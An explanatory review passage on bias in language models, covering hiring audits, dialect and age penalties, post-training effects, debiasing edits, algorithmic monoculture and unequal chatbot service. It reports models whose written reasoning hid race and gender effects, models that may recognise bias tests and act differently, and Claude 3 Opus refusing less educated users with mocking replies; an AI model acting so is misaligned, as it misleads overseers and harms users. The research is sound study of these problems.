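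Wang, Shen and Thaler compare the advantage for women to about one extra year of education. But the models gave a year of work experience more than four times the weight of a year of education, so the same advantage is worth a little under three months of experience.

### What post-training changed

To find out where these effects came from, the researchers compared ten models before and after post-training. They report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

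These percentages are large mainly because the starting values were tiny. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either, and the regression explained almost none of their choices. A model that picks nearly at random gives little weight to anything. When post-training makes its choices more decisive, every weight tends to grow. The weights on the five qualifications rose by 235% to 352%.

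The next table uses the published coefficients to divide each group's effect by the effect of work experience in the same models, which separates a change in bias from a general rise in decisiveness. It also converts each effect into how many times in 100 a candidate could expect to be chosen over an equally qualified rival from the comparison group.

| | Wins in 100, before | Wins in 100, after | Worth in experience, before | Worth in experience, after |
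|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6 | 53.2 | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black candidates | 50.5 | 52.4 | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates | 49.1 | 47.8 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Post-training changed applicants' chances, and disabled candidates lost slightly more often afterwards. Relative to the effect of experience, however, the disability penalty shrank, while the advantages for women and Black candidates rose only slightly, and those rises could be noise. Post-training made the models much better at reading CVs, and most of the growth in the demographic effects accompanied that improvement.

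Another weakness of the comparison is that models do not reliably follow instructions before post-training, so some of their near-random choices may reflect confusion about the task. One model needed so many retries to produce valid answers that the researchers left it out. The matched pairs also come only from Meta, Alibaba and the research institute Ai2, because the other developers in the study do not release suitable pre-trained versions.

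Candidates from the three groups who had no work experience did worse than their lack of experience alone would predict. Among post-trained models, the disability penalty was about 70% larger for candidates without experience. Economists call this pattern statistical discrimination, in which an evaluator who lacks information about a person relies on assumptions about the person's group.

Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that disabled candidates fare worst because post-training data covers them less. They checked the safety examples used to train Ai2's Olmo 3, whose data is public. Conversations that argue for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than equivalent ones about gender and 40% less common than those about race. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not retrain a model with more of these conversations to see whether the penalty would disappear.

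### Why audits of the same models disagree

Gao and colleagues signalled race with a name, while Wang, Shen and Thaler stated it. A name is a weaker signal that also hints at class and education, but it is closer to what a recruiter sees on a real CV. Stating race leaves no doubt about the group, which makes it easier for a model to apply whatever it learned about fairness in post-training. Gao and colleagues also asked for a separate yes or no on each candidate, so a model could accept both. Their gaps of zero to three percentage points therefore cannot be compared directly with an 8% or 9% change in the odds of being chosen over one other candidate. Both studies found that recent models tend to favour women and Black candidates when deciding whom to take forward.

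That agreement does not extend to pay. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women by 1.85 points in the yes-or-no audit, estimated $899 more for men when it acted as a regular recruiter.

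Part of the pay gap came from wording. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. The researchers then retested four models on 300 CVs, using the same descriptions for both genders. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of the models when the prompt described a regular recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert.

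*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested fourteen models on requests for financial help instead of job applications, presenting the requests either one at a time or in groups. When the models rated one request at a time, they scored Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than White claimants. When they ranked several requests together, they placed Asian claimants slightly lower than White claimants.

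Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000. When the requests differed only in the names, most models gave everyone the same amount. When the requests also described different situations, which made the test harder to recognise, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The models may have learned to recognise bias tests, or they may split the money equally because identical requests deserve equal sums. Either way, audits that change only the names can understate the gaps that appear when applicants differ in ordinary ways.

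### Dialect and other indirect signals

A person's writing can reveal their background even when their name doesn't. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from linguists, who play recordings of different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave models short texts in African American English and standard American English, including one set in which each pair of texts had the same meaning. Without mentioning race, they then asked the models to predict the writer's character, job or outcome in court.

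The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was one text, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% of the time when the defendant did not. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the result.

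Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, although its associations with their dialect were about as negative. Human raters can easily spot an insult to a named group, but the researchers found no examples in common feedback datasets that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which rate a model's answers during post-training, tend to give lower scores to text in African American English.

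Newer models also show racial bias when judging job candidates. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 called candidates hireable slightly more often when their names suggested they were Black rather than White, by an average of 3 percentage points. But all 19 called the writer of the same self-introduction hireable less often when it was in African American English, by an average of 31 points.

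Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors most often look for and left less visible kinds alone. In support of this, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable but less self-disciplined. The dialect result rests on only 15 pairs of self-introductions that the researcher wrote. Many applicants who speak African American English write formal applications in standard English, so the penalty is more likely to matter when software reads chat messages, interview transcripts or social media posts.

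Comparison can make bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects was wider when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it would see candidates when ranking them. Some other versions of Meta's Llama did not consistently show this effect.

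### Associations that explicit tests miss

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, later published in PNAS), Bai, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough information" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a standard bias benchmark. They then adapted a psychological test of association. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home or work, and asked it to write one of the names after each word.

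The score is the share of Julia's words that concern home plus the share of Ben's that concern work, minus 1. If Julia gets only home words and Ben only work words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If 3 of Julia's 7 words concern home and 6 of Ben's 7 concern work, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 0 means no association. Across eight models, the average score showed a bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

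The same researchers also tested decisions by having GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for a job as an executive and the other for a job as a secretary. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary's job. This looks like the opposite of what the recent hiring audits found, but the task required the model to give the candidates different jobs and offered no evidence about who was better qualified. It measures which candidate a model favors when it has no other basis for choosing, and that preference is less likely to decide the outcome when a CV lists real qualifications.

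Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the association test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. Without reasoning, the models' average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. When the models reasoned before answering, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's scores were 0.41 without reasoning and 0.13 with it, but they came from two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 barely changed. An audit run with reasoning switched off, as in the study by Gao and colleagues, may therefore misjudge a product that uses reasoning.

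### Instructions and internal edits

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests that gave the model little more than a CV, racial and gender gaps almost vanished. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

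The gaps in interview rates returned, reaching 12 percentage points and favouring Black and female candidates. For one Mistral model, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The gap remained when the researchers deleted phrases praising diversity, which are common in descriptions of company culture. The anti-bias instruction was present throughout and could have contributed, but it cannot be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction without one.

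For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A manager who read these explanations to check for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal calculations. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference as a direction that tracks race. Suppose texts about one group average 1 along this direction and texts about the other average 3. The edit moves every text to the midpoint, 2, which removes that signal and leaves the rest of the activation as it was. If v is the activation, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint, the edited activation is

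v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The edit runs at every layer of the model and uses a separate direction for gender. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college, which deleting names would not remove. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

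An employer that uses a model through the developer's servers cannot make this edit, because the edit requires access to the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four models with downloadable weights. They did not test it on bias related to disability or dialect, where the evidence of harm to disadvantaged groups is stronger.

To reduce dialect bias, Kondapally and colleagues further trained a model to give the same scores to both dialect versions of a tweet. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

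### What invented applicants leave out

Pairs of applications that are identical except for the name isolate the name's effect, but this design excludes most of what separates real applicants. If a model marks down career breaks, and women in the applicant pool have more of them, it could treat every matched pair equally and still reject more women. Only the results for actual applicants would show this. Invented applicants also never start the job, so nobody can check whether the model was right about them. That rules out tests such as equalised odds, which need a true outcome. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, so their audit contains no evidence on age bias.

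The tasks in these audits are also simplified. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title but no job description, and most of Karvonen and Marks's tests also lacked one. Employers usually buy a finished product with its own instructions and cut-offs, and adding just a paragraph about company culture can change the gap between groups by several points. Results for the model alone are a reason to test the product, but they cannot replace that test.

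Human review may not remove a model's bias when a person makes the final decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some races over others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

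### Correction or new discrimination

Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. Their design compares candidates who have the same record but different names, so if only the one with the Black-coded name gets an interview, the other has lost it because of a name. It does not help that candidate that other employers have treated Black applicants worse.

The argument for calling the gap a correction is based on the whole hiring process. Wang, Shen and Thaler describe the models as improving outcomes for historically marginalised groups compared with human employers. Suppose a model gives Black candidates a 9% advantage at the first stage and people decide the next. If those people put Black candidates at a 9% disadvantage, as the large companies did in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the two effects almost cancel out (1.09 × 0.91 = 0.99). With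 the 32% disadvantage from the international review, Black candidates would still be well behind (1.09 × 0.68 = 0.74).

A fair evaluator might also give more credit to candidates who faced greater obstacles in earning the same qualifications, since those qualifications may be a sign of greater ability. The models did give women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether this reflects an accurate inference or a harmful bias, and an audit of invented candidates cannot settle it.

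The correction argument has a practical weakness because nobody sets the size of the model's bias or targets it at the employers who discriminate. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of companies. A model with a fixed bias would overcompensate at most employers and do too little at the worst ones. The bias also varies between models and can change when an employer edits the prompt. An employer that wanted to offset a known disadvantage would have to measure it first, then choose a remedy openly.

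It also helps only some of the people who have a claim to that help. A Black applicant whose writing shows features of African American English may lose far more from the dialect than they gain from their name. The model penalizes disabled candidates and employers penalize them more, so in the same calculation their chances are 0.94 × 0.59, or about 55%, of those of an equally qualified candidate without a disability.

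## What happens when many organisations rely on the same few models

Most hiring audits test one model at a time, but job seekers apply to several employers, who often buy screening software from the same suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used tools from a single vendor, HireVue. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop.

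Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, each of which rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions and cut-off, they reject the same half, so 50% of applicants are rejected everywhere. Systemic exclusion, the rejection of a person by every decision-maker they apply to, becomes about 500 times more common in this example, even though an audit of any one employer would find the same rejection rate in both cases.

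### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Employers can lose from monoculture too. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

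Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer. When a human evaluator ranks them, each pair in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking, so the evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. The algorithm is slightly more accurate. Each wrong pair multiplies the probability by 0.46, so it puts the best candidate first 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

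| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm hires better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each averages 6.18, below the 6.21 they would average if both kept their evaluators. The loss falls on the firm that hires second, because it takes the runner-up from the same, possibly wrong, ranking instead of using an independent one. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, some algorithm produces this result for any level of human accuracy.

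The loss in this example is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The stronger worry is about the people every employer rejects.

### Real applicants and a shared vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained four years of records, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants with online games. The software was not a language model, but the records track real applicants across employers, which data from invented applications rarely do.

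Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers ran the same test on the invented applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent out for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). In that data, the share of applicants rejected every time was close to what independent decisions would produce, although the researchers had to treat similar CVs as one applicant to make the comparison.

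The pymetrics result is partly due to the system's design, because the company reused each person's game results for 330 days. Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice. Bommasani and colleagues also had the company score 939 people with 495 of its models, and every person passed at least 52 of them. But when they simulated applications to a plausible range of jobs, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. They had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of these rejections were mistakes.

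### Different models, similar mistakes

Switching to another vendor helps an applicant only if the new model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

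Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the employers' interview decisions were independent, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% includes sound rejections as well as shared mistakes.

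### Separating shared bias from shared judgement

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate the two. They tested one model from each of ten developers, before and after post-training. All ten models have downloadable weights and are small enough to run on a single chip.

The researchers built job adverts and candidate profiles from data on real vacancies and careers in 76 occupations, most of which require a degree. Each prompt contained one vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose which to interview. One candidate came in eight versions, with names and graduation dates that suggested each combination of race (Black or White), gender (man or woman) and age (22 to 35 or 45 to 58). The other candidate stayed the same. Each model judged every version 20 times, with each candidate listed first in half the trials. There were ten pairs per occupation,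 so each model made 76 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 choices.

The researchers tested eight versions of each candidate, which differed by demographic group. If a model picked a candidate in 60% of trials as a young White man and 50% as an older White man, the ten-point drop would be a bias. The researchers compared how different models' choices shifted across the eight versions. They also averaged each candidate's results over all eight, which removes the effect of group, and checked whether models favoured the same candidates. The average correlation between two models rose after post-training, by 0.09 for the biases and 0.38 for the candidates they favoured.

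Most of the new agreement therefore had nothing to do with race, gender or age. Some of it probably reflects better selection, because how well candidates' qualifications matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3%. But the second measure also captures any other shared tendency, such as a preference for certain universities.

The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models had made independent, evenly balanced choices, about 1% of candidates would have met this definition.

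| Share of candidates excluded | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Group with the lowest rate | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Group with the highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training worsened inequality between groups. The gap between the highest and lowest exclusion rates widened from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from almost three to less than two because exclusion rose steeply for everyone.

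### The penalty for age

After post-training, exclusion rates differed most by age, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. All ten post-trained models chose older candidates less often than younger ones, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Post-training widened this gap in eight of the ten models and increased the average gap by 3.6 points. Changes in racial and gender bias were less consistent and came largely from a few models.

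Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, so the researchers could see when the penalty grew. It doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. The model's response to qualifications also grew most at that stage. That makes the bias harder to remove without losing some of the response to qualifications, although one model is weak evidence.

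The profiles listed a job title, degree, school and skills, but no work history, so an older candidate with the same title as a recent graduate may have looked like someone whose career had stalled. A full CV might reduce that impression. Asking models for their opinions would not have revealed the penalty. In *BiasLab* (2026), nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when rating general statements about whom organisations should hire.

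The level of exclusion also depends heavily on the task. When the researchers asked models to score one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across groups rose from below 1% before post-training to between 47% and 55% afterwards. The rates again differed most by age. The 17.3% figure is therefore more useful as evidence that post-training makes models agree than as a forecast of how many applicants will be rejected everywhere.

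Human employers varied much more in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back on average, but the standard deviation of that gap across companies was 1.1 points. With a spread that large, many companies probably penalised older applicants little or not at all. Some companies favoured men and others women, so the average gender gap was close to zero. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

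An applicant who faced bias at one company could therefore hope for fairer treatment at the next. This is less true of racial bias, because the results were consistent with all 108 companies favouring White names at least slightly. The human and model penalties can't be compared in size, because the models were again given a forced choice.

### Why the harm may be smaller than it looks

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under monoculture, the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next. The example of ten employers that each reject half their applicants does not account for this because it fixes the pass mark and omits the number of posts each employer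 must fill.

This is a good answer to the fear that monoculture creates unemployment, but it doesn't settle who goes without work. If every model marks down older candidates, they will make up more of the ten people left without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a mix of algorithms can also shut out a group, and that bias is easier to find and correct in a single algorithm. That advantage depends on someone having access to check the algorithm and the power to change it.

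Monoculture also benefits some applicants. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one post to fill. People who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because several firms wanted them. Using the same model also reduced the advantage of having time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random.

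Agreement is also desirable when one candidate is clearly better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs whose relevant qualifications differed. Models did worse when the two CVs were similar, and in a large applicant pool many people are likely to be close to the cut-off.

Real employers also use different instructions, data and criteria. Gao and colleagues found in their audit of single models that the prompt can change a model's bias. Bone and colleagues gave all ten models the same prompts, and Kim and colleagues gave every employer in the interview simulation the same job description, so both studies may overstate agreement in a real market. Models can disagree even on a shared task. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models did not all reach the same final judgement on 39% of CVs.

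### Remedies and their costs

Kim and colleagues' simulation left 20% of candidates without interviews even though models were picked at random, so having employers use different models may not be enough. Firms also hired the best candidates when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate but more alike, so variety meant weaker hires. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can reach different decisions about the same person, but that standard training often fails to produce such variety unless developers aim for it. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms build their own post-training data, but this would be expensive, and an employer that cannot retrain its vendor's model could not use the data.

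Firms could average the scores of several models. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, this led to better hires than when each firm used its own algorithm or all firms shared a single ordinary one. But someone has to pay for all the models, and if all firms used the same average, they would still reject the same people.

Randomisation directly reduces the number of applicants whom every employer screens out. Suppose the ten employers with the same model each send a random tenth of their rejected applicants to a human recruiter. A rejected applicant then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being passed over by all ten, so the share of all applicants whom no recruiter sees falls from 50% to about 17%. Each employer reviews 55 of every 100 applications instead of 50. An employer that can review only 50 must drop five that the model rated higher.

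Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that such allocations should involve some randomness. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with weaker claims to a good should still have some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, since fairness may require giving a job to the person with the strongest claim. But employers also have a practical reason to randomise, because if a shared system never selects a certain kind of candidate, nobody learns whether its low ratings were wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture.

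A regulator could also monitor the whole market, which audits of individual tools do not cover. Bone and colleagues want standard tests of how closely different firms' biases match. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to track exclusion directly, but the workforce figures that large American employers report each year are anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to follow one person's applications. Vendors' records could make this possible, but linking them raises privacy concerns, and critical findings may discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily. The researchers therefore suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. Even then, a regulator might have no power to help people whom every employer had rejected, because discrimination law covers only certain characteristics, such as race, sex and age.

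## Whether chatbots serve all their users equally well

A chatbot can serve some users worse than others by giving them less accurate, less detailed or more condescending answers, or by refusing to help them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user in the conversation. Hiring audits, by contrast, measure fairness towards job applicants whom a model evaluates for an employer.

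### What equal service could mean

Suppose a nurse and a bus driver both ask a chatbot what a blood pressure reading of 150 over 95 means. Under the strictest standard, their answers should differ no more than they would if one person asked twice. Researchers can test for this by changing only a name or a line of biography, without deciding which answer is better. But under this standard it is also unfair to explain a term to the bus driver and not to the nurse, who already knows it.

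Under a standard of equal accuracy, a chatbot may word its answers differently for different users, but it must get the facts right equally often for all of them and not withhold facts from any of them. Testing this requires questions with known answers. Equal usefulness is a stricter standard, because each user must be able to do what they set out to do. A bus driver may need a longer answer than a nurse to the same medical question, so giving both the same answer could fail this standard. Measuring usefulness requires asking users what they wanted or following what they did next.

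Some designers of AI assistants try to combine personalisation with consistency across users. A prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, lets an assistant adapt its framing and examples to the user even when the core answer is the same for everyone.

### Swapping the user's name

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied names because ChatGPT can store them. At the time, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. They took 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users had sent between late 2023 and January 2024, and sorted most of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter. OpenAI's models then answered the prompts again as if the users had different names. The researchers used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

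The team used a second model, GPT-4o, to compare the answers and report totals, so that people would have to read fewer private chats. Human raters checked its judgement only on public conversations. Outside researchers can copy the method but cannot rerun the study on the same chats.

Researchers gave GPT-4o two answers to a prompt without saying which user name had produced each. They asked it whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would have to go to whom. In an earlier version, they had told it who received each answer. GPT-4o then classified almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the stated recipients.

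A pair of answers can match a stereotype by chance, so the study subtracts the share of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the share that match it. For example, one prompt asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model chooses education for 60% of users with female names and 40% of users with male names. A random pair with one answer from each group will match the stereotype (education for the woman, engineering for the man) 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and reverse it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, which gives a score of 20 percentage points. If names had no effect, the two rates would be equal and the score would be zero.

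On a random sample of chats, the gender bias score was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest in open-ended writing. GPT-3.5-turbo scored above 2% when writing stories, while the five newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The team also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training, and found roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias as after it. When GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's answers, their accuracy, clarity and general quality showed no significant difference by gender or race.

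The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's stereotype ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. GPT-4o was judging answers from a closely related model, so the two could share blind spots. The prompt stayed the same, so the test could not detect effects of how people write or what they ask about.

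The team also looked for differences other than stereotypes. GPT-4o rated the answer for the female name as using simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only moderately with these ratings. Simpler answers can be better, but these users had not asked for them, and a first name is weak evidence of what someone already knows.

### What memory and personal details change

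The stereotype scores were about twice as high when ChatGPT had the user's name in its memory as when the user had entered it in a settings box. Memory can also hold much more than a name. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users put the same 13 prompts to their own accounts. When the researchers asked the underlying models, with no user history, to recommend companies, Tesla appeared 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts.

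Answers varied between users on factual questions as well as on recommendations, where users may want variety. On one medical exam question, each of the four possible answers went to at least one user. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the result does not show how often personal history changes a factual answer. It shows only that answers differed between individuals, not that any group received worse service.

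In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a psychological test of emotional understanding, with questions such as what Kevin is most likely to feel when he gets an unexpected promotion. In some runs the model's memory described the user as wealthy and well connected, and in others as someone facing economic or social barriers. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

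| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six models did significantly better for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 points, and one small model did better for disadvantaged users. These differences are losses of accuracy, not helpful adjustments, because the questions concern other people and the researchers had removed any whose answer might reasonably depend on who was asking. For some models, adding any user profile lowered accuracy more than what the profile said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost almost 11 points even when the profile described an advantaged user. The test had only 33 questions after the removals, so each question is worth three points.

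Fang and colleagues then trained two small models on 500 examples in which the preferred answer ignored irrelevant personal details. In one model, a 5.5-point gap in favour of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged users. That model's score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, perhaps because it had learned to disregard part of its prompts.

In older experiments, models treated users more harshly when the users described themselves in the prompt. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Among its refusals to less educated users, 44% contained condescending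 or mocking language, and the model sometimes imitated broken English. Developers have since replaced all three models in the study, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures.

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with an explicit biography. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that chatbots receive names and earlier conversations far more often than statements of identity. Experiments that use explicit biographies may therefore reveal little about ordinary use.

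### Dialect, fluency and language

*Dialect vs Demographics* compares how a user's stated identity and dialect affect a chatbot's replies. The researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete about 2,200 short passages on gender, race, religion and politics for each type of user. When requests did not mention race, the model gave evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, to 95 in standard English and 116 in African American English. When the user said he was Black, it evaded 630, so stating an identity had a much larger effect than dialect. The other model in the study, from Alibaba, refused nothing. The researchers conveyed dialect through one sentence they wrote themselves, which is a much weaker signal than a person's own messages. Dialect has had larger effects when models judge the writer, as in the hiring audits.

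A user's fluency in English also affects the answers they get. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for help with writing, mostly for everyday tasks such as editing or drafting. They had a model translate the Chinese requests into English at several levels of skill, and scored content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling) from 1 to 4. Then 34 open-weight models answered 5,000 of the requests, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

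Each extra point on one aspect of fluency was associated with an answer that was 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Moving from the lowest to the highest score on the most influential aspect would therefore add about 0.4 points, which the researchers estimate is as much as making the model a hundred times larger. Some of this difference may reflect vague or undeveloped requests rather than poor English, because such requests receive low content scores. The grading model's scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with human scores.

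The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but their answers tended to match the organisation and vocabulary of the request. A simple reply may suit someone who writes simply, but the chatbot serves people worse when they want a job application in better English than their own, even if every sentence is correct.

People who write in their own language face a different gap. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in English and 13 other languages. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability in that language, θ, and the difficulty of the question, b:

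P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

On questions that required no local knowledge, models' ability was higher in English than in any of the other languages. The next table shows the average gaps as differences in accuracy on a question that a model would answer correctly 80% of the time in English.

| Language | Gap in ability | Accuracy in that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.37 | 73% |
| Chinese | −0.44 | 72% |
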